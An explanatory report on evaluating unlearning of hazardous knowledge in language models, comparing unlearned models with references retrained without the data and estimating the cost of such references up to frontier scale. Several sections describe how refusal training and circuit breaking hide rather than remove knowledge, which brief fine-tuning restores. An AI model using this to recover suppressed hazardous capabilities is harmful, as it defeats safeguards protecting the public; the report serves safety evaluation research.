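# The cost of language models trained without hazardous knowledge, and what small ones can show about large ones

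## What a never-trained reference model is and what it is compared with

A never-trained reference model is a language model that researchers train from scratch without a particular body of text, such as everything about dangerous viruses, while keeping the rest of the training the same. When a developer says it has removed knowledge of those viruses from another model, researchers can compare that model with the reference, which shows how a model behaves if it never had the knowledge.

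A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, when the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet, and gradually changes the weights to improve the predictions. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), this takes weeks or months on thousands of graphics processors for general-purpose models. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller collection, such as to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. In an open-weight release, the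 developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and fine-tune the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

The difference between removed and hidden knowledge matters most when a model's weights are released openly, because anyone who downloads the model can try to recover what is hidden. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make open models resist tampering and concluded that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undid them.

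### Unlearning as closeness to a retrained model

Let D be the whole training set and F the forget set, the part of D whose influence should be absent. The retain set R is the rest of D. The target model was trained on all of D, and someone claims to have since removed F's influence from it. The reference model, Train(R), is the result of running the same training procedure on R alone.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, set out the definition in two strengths. Training involves chance (the starting weights are random, for one thing), so two runs on identical data give two different models. The definition therefore compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as the models that Train(R) produces. Hardly anyone can reach that with a large model, so most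 work relaxes it to a distance and a tolerance τ:

Dist( Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(R) ) ≤ τ

The distance can compare the models' weights or their behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. One popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any single record in its data. It requires that, for every set of possible outcomes, the probability that the unlearned model falls in that set is at most e^ε times the reference's probability, plus δ, and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Other distances are reasonable too. Yoon and his co-authors require only that the distance always be measured to a model retrained without F.

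This definition does not require the target to do badly at anything. If the facts in F also appear in another document in R, the reference will know them, and a correctly unlearned target should know them too. The definition can also be stricter than people expect. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and the model became better at mathematics in general. The target would have to lose that general improvement, to whatever extent the reference lacks it, so blocking only those solutions would not be enough.

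A single reference is also only one draw from Train(R). *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, does not treat such a model as a gold standard because it depends on one training recipe, other runs on the same retained data could be equally valid, and the retained data may overlap in content with the data to be forgotten. Training several references would in principle show how much of a gap is due to chance, but training even one is expensive.

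### Why a low score on forget questions proves little

In an invented example of this problem, models answer 100 four-option questions about a plant virus, and an answer counts only if the model writes down the correct option. The original model scores 72. A reference model trained on no documents about this virus has still learned ordinary biology, so it can rule out the implausible options and scores 34. A developer then fine-tunes the original model to answer every question about viruses with an apology, and its score falls to 0.

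If lower is better, the apologising model has won by a wide margin. But a model that had never met the subject would have scored 34, and the zero only tells us that somebody trained the model to stay silent. Another developer's method might bring the score to 35, which looks far worse on the usual league table and is far closer to the reference. (Even 35 settles nothing by itself, for reasons that come below.)

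This confusion appears in published research. Yoon and co-authors point to TOFU, an unlearning benchmark that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted unlearning as successful when the model stopped giving the old answers.

*Deep Ignorance* reports experiments close to the example. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They also took a model trained on the unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject. On multiple-choice questions about the subject, the circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones, which on its own would suggest that they had less knowledge of it. (On a version that hides the options, the filtered models scored slightly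 lower.) The team then fine-tuned both kinds on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not specifically about biological threats. The filtered models' scores stayed the same, while the circuit-broken models' scores quickly recovered. WikiText can hardly have taught them the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights after circuit breaking.

A relearning test fine-tunes the model on the missing material itself and measures how fast the knowledge appears. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was already there, but even a model that never had it will learn something from the training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, named the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with such tests, because a given number of steps does not show whether the information was hidden or gone. They added that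 some unlearning methods work specifically by making fine-tuning slower, which would make a model seem to lack knowledge it still has. A never-trained reference supplies the missing baseline, since its learning curve shows how fast a model without the knowledge learns from the same training.

Deeb and Roger found a way to work without a never-trained baseline for one kind of knowledge. They split a set of supposedly unlearned facts into five parts, fine-tuned the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. The facts were meant to be independent, like the years of unrelated historical events, so that learning some would not teach the others. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the held-back part. This is strong evidence that the facts had been hidden rather than removed. But it depends on an assumption about a never-trained model,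 that learning four parts would not improve its accuracy on the fifth. This assumption is much more plausible for dates than for a connected subject like virology, where one fact helps with the next.

The clearest case for testing relearning against a reference comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters (weights) on English and Korean text, with Korean as the forget set, and a reference of the same design, which they call an "oracle", on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the fine-tuned model picked it up much faster than the reference did. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same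 outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference.

So a model can match the reference on every forget question and still have the knowledge. The 35 in the invented example therefore can't show whether the knowledge is gone until someone fine-tunes both models and compares the curves. The experiment is tiny by current standards, and a whole language is an odd stand-in for a hazardous subject, because Korean made up half of the training data and virology would make up a small fraction. But even a small counterexample refutes the claim that matching outputs is enough.

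### When nobody can retrain the model

Yoon and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims unlearning should name the reference model and say where it came from. Ideally, it is a model retrained on R with matched settings. If that is out of reach, they ask for the strongest reasonable proxy, such as a smaller retraining study or the last copy of the model saved before F entered training, and a statement of what the proxy does and does not approximate. They also want the comparison to cover whether fine-tuning restores the forgotten knowledge and how well the model performs on everything it was supposed to keep, in addition to scores on forget questions.

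A never-trained reference seems of little use for frontier models, because nobody is going to retrain one to check a claim about a small part of its data. Retraining takes too much compute, and outsiders often have neither the training data nor the code. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) give retraining as the standard definition of unlearning but say that it is generally infeasible for large language models. They substitute a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should keep everything else.

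Yoon and his co-authors reply that a claim means the same thing whether or not it can be tested. A developer that cannot test whether a model matches Train(R) lacks evidence that it does. The developer can then defend a proxy or make a weaker claim that it can test, such as that the model does not disclose the material under certain attacks.

The reply seems right that the definition shouldn't change to fit the budget, because that would make every claim easier to meet and harder to interpret. But it doesn't settle how good a proxy is. Requiring a developer to state what a proxy fails to approximate is good practice, but readers still won't know how large the failure is. A reference model a hundred times smaller than the target might be nearly as good as a full-size one or nearly worthless.

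Whether retraining is infeasible also depends on the size of the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining billion-parameter models as computationally infeasible, and reports that none of the method families reviewed achieves forgetting equivalent to retraining. Yet the *Deep Ignorance* team pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Retraining is infeasible for the largest commercial models, but at a few billion parameters it is possible for those who can afford it.

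### Deleting a dataset and removing a subject

So far F has been a known set of documents, as in a court order or privacy request, where someone can list the files. A developer who wants its model to know nothing useful about biological weapons has no such list. Someone has to draw a line between hazardous and ordinary biology, and two careful people will draw it in different places. Yoon and his co-authors would not call this unlearning, because its goal comes from a policy about what the model should do. This report uses the word more broadly, but their distinction matters for what one can prove with a reference model.

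A filter determines which training documents count as being about the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a short last stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data. A weaker version sent the flagged annealing documents to a trained classifier and removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. The same team, working toward the same purpose, thus produced two forget sets, and the larger was nearly twice the size of the smaller at the annealing stage.

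Each choice of F gives a different reference, so a mistake in F makes the comparison less accurate. If the filter misses documents, the reference contains some of the hazardous knowledge, and a target can match it while retaining just as much. If the filter removes too much, as this team deliberately chose to risk, the reference may lack harmless biology, and a target that matches it has lost more than intended. Matching the reference is the entire goal when the aim is to remove a fixed dataset, but when the aim is to remove a hazardous subject, a match is only evidence of success, and its reliability depends on the filter.

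Researchers also need a way to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. They usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Public questions about real weapons would help attackers, so the benchmark covers precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge instead. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

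The questions have four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part. A model could reach that score without knowing any virology, which is one more reason to check what a never-trained model scores before interpreting another model's score. To fix this, the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side.

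### What a reference should share with its target

The comparison works only if the missing data is the main difference between the two models, so it matters most that they match in size, training recipe and later training.

Model size affects the results of both kinds of test. A larger model would probably guess better from general knowledge and learn the subject faster when taught it. A reference much smaller than the target may therefore score lower and learn more slowly than a never-trained model of the target's size. A target that had really unlearned the subject would then appear to have kept some knowledge of it.

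The recipe includes the architecture, the amount of text, its order and the settings of the training run. The definition doesn't specify whether to replace F with other text after removing it. Lee and colleagues did not replace it in their language experiment, so the bilingual model trained on 2 billion tokens (word fragments) and the reference on 1 billion. In a parallel experiment with arithmetic, they replaced it with additional English text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, 550 billion, by making slightly more than one full pass through the remaining data. Without replacement text, the reference gets less practice at everything. With it, the reference sees some other text more often than the target did. Neither difference should matter much if F is small, but either might if F is half the data.

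Later training is the easiest of the three to overlook. Commercial models are fine-tuned for conversation and refusals after pretraining, and a reference model without that fine-tuning will behave differently for reasons unrelated to F. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no instruction tuning, so they are a good match for their own unfiltered baseline but a poor one for a finished chat model. Giving the reference model the same later training fixes this only if that training data is filtered too, since a few thousand fine-tuning examples on virology would teach the model the subject it is meant not to know.

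## What it costs to train one filtered model with 7 billion parameters

Each fully filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* represents about 15,600 GPU-hours of training (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour). At October 2026 rental prices, that costs roughly $43,000. The project's computing contract was worth $476,000, but the resulting models represent only about four full training runs. O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail to work through both figures.

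### The training run

Each model has 6.86 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an older open model from EleutherAI. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the project with the UK AI Security Institute. The team pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a collection of English web pages that its makers had already screened for quality. The annealing stage added 50 billion tokens, half from DCLM pages the models had not seen and most of the rest from academic papers, Wikipedia and a large set of tasks written as instructions.

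The team deliberately included more science than usual in the annealing mix so that the unfiltered model would do well on the biology part of WMDP. If that model had scored near chance, a filtered one could hardly have scored lower, and the comparison would have shown nothing about the effect of filtering. The team therefore trained only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public questions, without trying to match the best models of this size, and spent the rest of its budget on filtering experiments.

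This stopping rule keeps the cost low because each model trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, and compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If the target model had the same 6.86 billion parameters but 5.5 trillion training tokens, a matching reference would cost ten times as much as the one priced here.

### From operations to GPU-hours

The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6PD

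where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. This forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, or 2PD over the whole run.

Training then works backwards through the layers to find out how to change the weights. Each layer needs two calculations here, each about as large as its share of the forward pass. One gives the effect of the layer's own weights on the error. The other gives the effect of its inputs, which the layer before it needs in turn. The backward pass therefore takes 4PD. (The appendix prints 2PD, evidently a slip, because the total would then be 4PD instead of 6PD.)

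The team's runs used 8.32PD, mainly because of a memory-saving method called activation checkpointing. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so the training software keeps a few and recomputes the others when it needs them. Recomputing everything amounts to another forward pass, which adds 2PD and brings the total to 8PD. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.32PD to other factors, which they don't name. One is probably attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, because the computation it needs also depends on the length of the text, which a formula made only of P and D leaves out.

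With the numbers filled in, one complete run takes

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOP

The team trained on a cluster of 128 Nvidia H100 processors, which averaged 558 trillion operations per second each. Dividing the total number of operations by that speed gives 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on the cluster.

The team reports a utilisation of 56%, measured against the H100's peak speed, which Nvidia gives as 989 trillion operations per second for this kind of arithmetic. That percentage includes the recomputed operations, which researchers normally leave out when they compare the efficiency of training runs. On the 6PD basis, the utilisation is about 41% (56% × 6 / 8.32). The cost of this run is the same either way, but combining 6PD with the 56% figure to budget for another such run would give about 11,300 GPU-hours, which is 28% too low.

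### The price at current rental rates

H100 rental prices vary. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals from specialised cloud companies stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October 2026. The median of 36 advertised rates was higher, at $3.53, though the two measures draw on different data. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives Massed Compute's list price as $2.73, close to the index. At the expensive end, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prepaid blocks of time from Amazon Web Services at $5.97.

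| Rate | Per H100-hour | One run of 15,632 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Index of completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $42,800 |
| Median advertised rate (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $55,200 |
| Amazon prepaid blocks (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $93,300 |

The figures in the last column are calculated. A reasonable central figure is $43,000 for a team that can get the going rate, but the run needs 128 processors at once with fast connections between them, which the cheapest listings may not offer.

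The hourly price on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Akash Network, which sells cloud computing. At the October price, the same training run would have cost $26,600. Demand took up even the new supply of more efficient processors, which many in the industry had expected to lower prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026.

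### Why the contract was so much larger

The $476,000 contract covered all the project's pretraining runs. The team does not give the number of runs, but the models it released imply a minimum. They include four checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) from the end of the 500-billion-token stage, one trained without filtering and three with filters of different strengths. The team also released six models that continued from these checkpoints through annealing.

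The training runs total 4 × 500 + 6 × 50 = 2,300 billion tokens, equivalent to 4.2 complete runs or about 65,000 GPU-hours. Dividing the contract by those hours gives a little over $7 per productive hour. This price is calculated from the model list, not reported by the team. Two further models, which the team trained with deliberately corrupted biology texts, may each have needed an annealing run. Including those runs lowers the figure to almost exactly $7.

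That is still more than twice the October 2026 index, and higher than Amazon's rate. The team signed its contract in a different market, so price could explain part of the difference. The contract may also cover failed runs, unreleased runs, and idle time on the cluster. O'Brien and colleagues thank Prime Intellect, a computing company, for its help with hardware problems during pretraining, so some time was probably wasted. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, $476,000 would rent 128 H100s for about eight weeks, but the released models account for only three of those weeks.

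A team training a model of this kind might bring the cost close to $43,000 if it repeats the published recipe with the published code and data. If it has to develop its own filter and recipe, it should probably plan for something nearer $114,000 per full run, which is the contract amount divided by 4.2.

### Variants that share a checkpoint

Training six models separately would have taken about 94,000 GPU-hours. The team saved 30% of that by reusing checkpoints. For example, it annealed two models from the checkpoint with the strong filter, one on strongly filtered data and the other on weakly filtered data. Each further variant from an existing checkpoint needs only the 50-billion-token annealing stage, which is 9% of a full run, or about 1,400 GPU-hours ($3,900 at the index price).

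Repeating only the annealing stage from a shared checkpoint is a cheap way to find out how much the filter matters late in training, when the share of scientific text is highest. But it produces a model never trained on the hazardous subject only if the checkpoint itself was trained on filtered data. The unfiltered checkpoint was already trained on 500 billion tokens that included the subject. Changing the pretraining filter, or filtering for another subject from the start, means paying for the other 91% of training again.

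### What filtering adds

The filter has to work through more than 400 million documents, and having a large language model read each one would be expensive, so the team uses a keyword search. The search is a plain text lookup that runs on ordinary processors, and it clears most documents without further review. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted the search terms and checked whether each one pointed to the subject by itself. After the team dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, 6,178 remained.

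In the team's tests, the keyword list flagged 98% of the documents on the subject, but it also flagged a lot of harmless text. In a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the flagged documents were on the subject. The optional next stage is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads each flagged document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a very strict threshold.

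O'Brien and colleagues itemise the GPU work for their most expensive version, which uses the classifier in both pretraining and annealing:

| Job | FLOP | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling documents with Llama | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic documents with Llama | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Classifying the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
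| Classifying the annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

The total falls to 0.61% if the classifier reviews only the annealing data, as in what the paper calls the weak filter. More than two thirds of the work in the table went into preparing examples for the classifier, which a team needs to do only once per subject, however many models it trains.

Filtering takes a much larger share of rented GPU time than of operations. The complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of a training run (arithmetic). At the speed of the pretraining runs, the classifier's operations would have taken fewer than 40 GPU-hours. The team doesn't explain the difference. The GPUs probably sat idle while CPUs searched the text for keywords, and a small classifier may also use H100s inefficiently. A better-organised pipeline could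 run the keyword search on cheaper machines. But a team that rented the same cluster for the same time would pay about $7,900 at the index price, a much larger share of the training bill than the paper's "less than 1%" suggests.

Even so, applying a filter costs far less than testing whether it works. Raising the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 takes one edit to a settings file. The team removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents with the higher threshold, compared with 8.42% under the strong filter. The team had to pretrain another model on 500 billion tokens to learn how this change affected the model's knowledge.

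### Costs outside the training run

The filter depends on expert labels, which O'Brien and colleagues did not have to buy. They trained the classifier on two sets of papers already assembled for WMDP, the ones behind the keyword list and 66,360 on general biology. They also had Llama label about 75,000 web documents, but this still depended on the experts' work, because they chose Llama's instructions by checking its answers against labelled examples. For a subject without a collection like this, somebody has to pay specialists to decide which documents are hazardous and then to write the test questions.

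Testing the finished model costs much less than training it. O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks on each model they tested, using up to 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, then repeated the attacks with harmless Wikipedia text. If fine-tuning were as efficient as pretraining, one attack would take about nine GPU-hours and all eight around 70, less than 0.5% of a training run (arithmetic). Fine-tuning on small batches is less efficient, so the true figure may be several times higher, but still small. The team ran these tests on Isambard, a British computing cluster, and developed its filters on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. The $476,000 therefore seems to exclude the cost of both the tests and the filter development.

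Measuring how much of the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model is due to chance requires repeated training runs, which would cost much more. Three runs of each model with different random seeds (the numbers that set the starting weights and other random parts of training) would take about 94,000 GPU-hours and cost $257,000 at the index price.

The released suite contains one model for each combination of filters, so it does not directly show how much repeated training runs differ. The team repeated its attacks and reports the spread of the results, but that spread reflects chance in the attacks, not in the pretraining. Repeating only the annealing stage would cost 9% as much as a full run, though it would miss any differences that arose during the first 500 billion tokens. Variation between runs may not matter much when the gap between two models is large, but it matters more when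 a target comes within a few points of its reference, because a second reference from the same recipe might differ from the first by just as much.

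## How the cost grows towards frontier scale

The cost of a reference model rises with the square of its size if the developer increases the training text in proportion to the parameters. In the formula C = 6PD, the number of tokens D is then a fixed ratio k times P, so

C = 6P × kP = 6kP²

A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the arithmetic for each token and trains on ten times as many tokens, so its training takes 100 times the compute.

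For example, suppose a team scales up the *Deep Ignorance* recipe and keeps its ratio of 80 tokens per parameter:

7 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²² FLOP

70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The larger model would take about 1.6 million H100-hours at the GPU efficiency of the original runs, which would cost roughly $4.5 million at the October 2026 index price of $2.74 an hour. At that price, the project's whole $476,000 contract would pay for a single training run of a model with about 23 billion parameters.

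The team could save money by keeping the text at 560 billion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model would then cost only ten times as much as the small one, about $450,000, but it would have just 8 tokens per parameter. The usual figure for the best balance between text and model size at a given amount of compute is 20 tokens per parameter, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses that ratio as its unit of training budget. Developers often use far more text per parameter, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

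Measured GPU-hours grow roughly with the square of model size when the training data grows in proportion. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing mixtures of training data, reports 1.7 GPU-hours for a model with 100 million parameters trained on 3.2 billion tokens, and 233 GPU-hours for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 32 billion tokens. That is a 137-fold increase, compared with the 100-fold increase expected from the square. The larger run used 16 GPUs, and communication between them may explain part of the excess.

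### What real training runs have used

Within one family of models, though, the GPU time needed for training may grow only in proportion to size. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on nearly the same amount of text. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured 246,513 GPU-hours for the smaller base model and 1,120,912 for the larger one. The larger model has 4.6 times the parameters and used 4.5 times the GPU-hours.

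A matched reference has to be trained on as many tokens as its target, whatever the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters. The Olmo 3 7B base model is about the same size as the *Deep Ignorance* models, but it took 16 times as many GPU-hours because its developers trained it on 11 times as much text and included later training stages in the GPU-hour count. Longer inputs and other details of the runs explain part of the remaining difference.

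The table below gives recent runs by developers who publish their figures, with Grok 4 for comparison. The Olmo figures come from Morrison and colleagues and from the developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model trained on more than 1,000 languages, and *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes a model that an open research project trained on Google's chips. The entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss comes from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. A dash means these sources give no figure.

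| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* model | 6.86 billion | 0.55 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² * | 15,632 (H100) | – |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ * | 246,513 (H100) | – |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ * | 1,120,912 (H100) | $2.75 million, with later training |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ * | – | – |
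| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 6 million (GH200) | – |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion, 5 billion active | – | – | 2.1 million (H100) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 (older, 2024) | – | – | – | – | $5.576 million |
| Grok 4 | – | – | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 246 million (H100) | $490 million (outside estimate) |

\* Calculated as 6PD from the main pretraining stage.

The gpt-oss model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its training compute depends on its 5 billion active parameters, not all 120 billion, so the total size of such a model is a poor guide to what a reference would cost. Training gpt-oss still took more GPU-hours than training Olmo 3 32B, presumably because OpenAI used much more text or much more reinforcement learning.

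Published GPU-hours can also leave out time that developers pay for. The 6 million hours for Apertus exclude failures, downtime and an inefficient early period. Its developers estimate that a repeat run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues give a training speed for Olmo 3 32B of 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens would take 780,000 GPU-hours, but the main pretraining stage occupied the cluster for about 977,000, including restarts after crashes. A team that uses the training formula to price a reference should expect to pay perhaps a quarter more than the result.

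### How far away the frontier is

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public compute estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 22,000 times the *Deep Ignorance* model's 2.3 × 10²² FLOP on the same 6PD basis. At a fixed ratio of text to parameters, that increase in compute corresponds to a model about 150 times larger.

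The $490 million estimate for Grok 4 uses rental prices of about $2 per H100-hour. At the October 2026 index price, the same 246 million hours would cost $674 million. These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI based them on what was known about Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. xAI's public statements on the subject are often vague.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so it had no larger estimate for any of that year's closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Someone may have trained a larger model, but most developers no longer publish the numbers needed to tell. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch sometimes infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, but these estimates are too rough for calculating the cost of a reference.

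The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six). Continuing that trend from Grok 4 for the 14 months to September 2026 gives about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 140,000 times the small reference. But individual models can differ greatly from the trend. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100 times with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI identifies GPT-5 as an exception, which used less than GPT-4.5.

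Some important commercial models were also trained in far smaller runs than the largest of their time. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Mollick added this in a note to an article, and Willison (2025) quoted the note on his blog. A reference for a model like that would cost more than a university could afford, but only a small part of a large developer's budget.

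### Matching the rest of the training

A reference for a finished model has to go through the same later training stages as that model. Olmo 3's stages are typical. Its developers fine-tuned the base model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

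For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo that answers directly, these stages added only 7,128 GPU-hours beyond the shared base, or 0.6%. The version that reasons at length before answering needed 96,561, or 8.6%. Most of the extra compute goes to generating the attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Morrison and colleagues found that this took 87% of the energy used in the reasoning version's separate later training. To make Olmo 3.1 Think, the Olmo team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which works out to about 113,000 more GPU-hours.

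So for an open model of this kind, repeating the later training costs much less than repeating the pretraining. This might not hold for closed models whose developers spend a larger share of compute on reinforcement learning. The later stages can also be long. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a new version of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, which its developers trained on roughly 2 trillion further tokens of text, images and audio. A reference for it would need filters that detect hazardous material in images and audio as well as text.

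Pretraining itself may be hard to repeat exactly. The Marin team made changes while its 32-billion-parameter model was training, including a switch of architecture, partly to deal with instability. A filtered twin might not become unstable at the same point. Its developers could make every change at the same step as in the original run, even if the twin doesn't need it, or use the final design from the start. Both choices are defensible, but the second introduces a difference unrelated to the missing data.

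#### Teachers and synthetic data

Text written by other models can carry hazardous knowledge back into the reference. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on older AMD processors to generate data for the later stages of training and select problems for reinforcement learning. A reference could reuse this data with almost no extra compute if a filter removed the hazardous parts. To be sure that none of a teacher's hazardous knowledge remained, the developer would have to train a new teacher on filtered data and generate the data again.

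Training a filtered teacher can take far more compute than making the model it teaches. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives compute figures for three small models trained to copy the output probabilities of Apertus 8B. For the student with 4 billion parameters, computing the teacher's outputs took 1.4 × 10²² FLOP and training the student took 2.0 × 10²². Training the teacher had taken 3.7 × 10²³. Making a reference with a newly trained filtered teacher would therefore take about 12 times as much compute as making the student did. The FLOP figures are about half what the usual formulas give, but the comparison between them still holds.

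Keeping the old teacher and filtering only the student's text would avoid this expense. It may work well enough, since the student would never train on a document about the subject. But the teacher's probabilities on ordinary biology text reflect everything it learned, including the material missing from the student's data, so strictly speaking, the reference model would have had some access to that knowledge.

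Sometimes the teacher belongs to a competitor. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax could filter those exchanges, but it couldn't retrain Claude without the hazardous subject. The developer of such a model can't build a reference with a filtered teacher at any budget unless the competitor cooperates.

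### How heavy a second run is for the developer

The company that made the target can train a twin for less than it spent developing the target, because most of the computing in a development project goes into deciding how to train the model. Developers try different data mixtures and settings, train models they never release, and lose time to failed runs. The company can reuse the results of all this work when it trains the twin.

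Development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours used to build Olmo 3, not counting synthetic data. The share was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, and above 90% in every later stage. Repeating the final training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, from the base onwards, would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or 15% of what the project had already used, and cost about $3.3 million at the October 2026 index price (arithmetic).

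Denain and Wu found similar proportions at three companies. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They took the two Chinese companies' total spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of each released model from its training compute. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model whose cost is uncertain. Leaving out that model's final training run lowers the figure to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes the model's development costs.

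At these rates, repeating every final run would raise a company's spending on research compute by between a tenth and a quarter, and repeating one run would raise it by less. Experiments tend to leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so a second run would be a larger share of operations than of spending. These figures also cover only three companies, and the OpenAI figure is from 2024.

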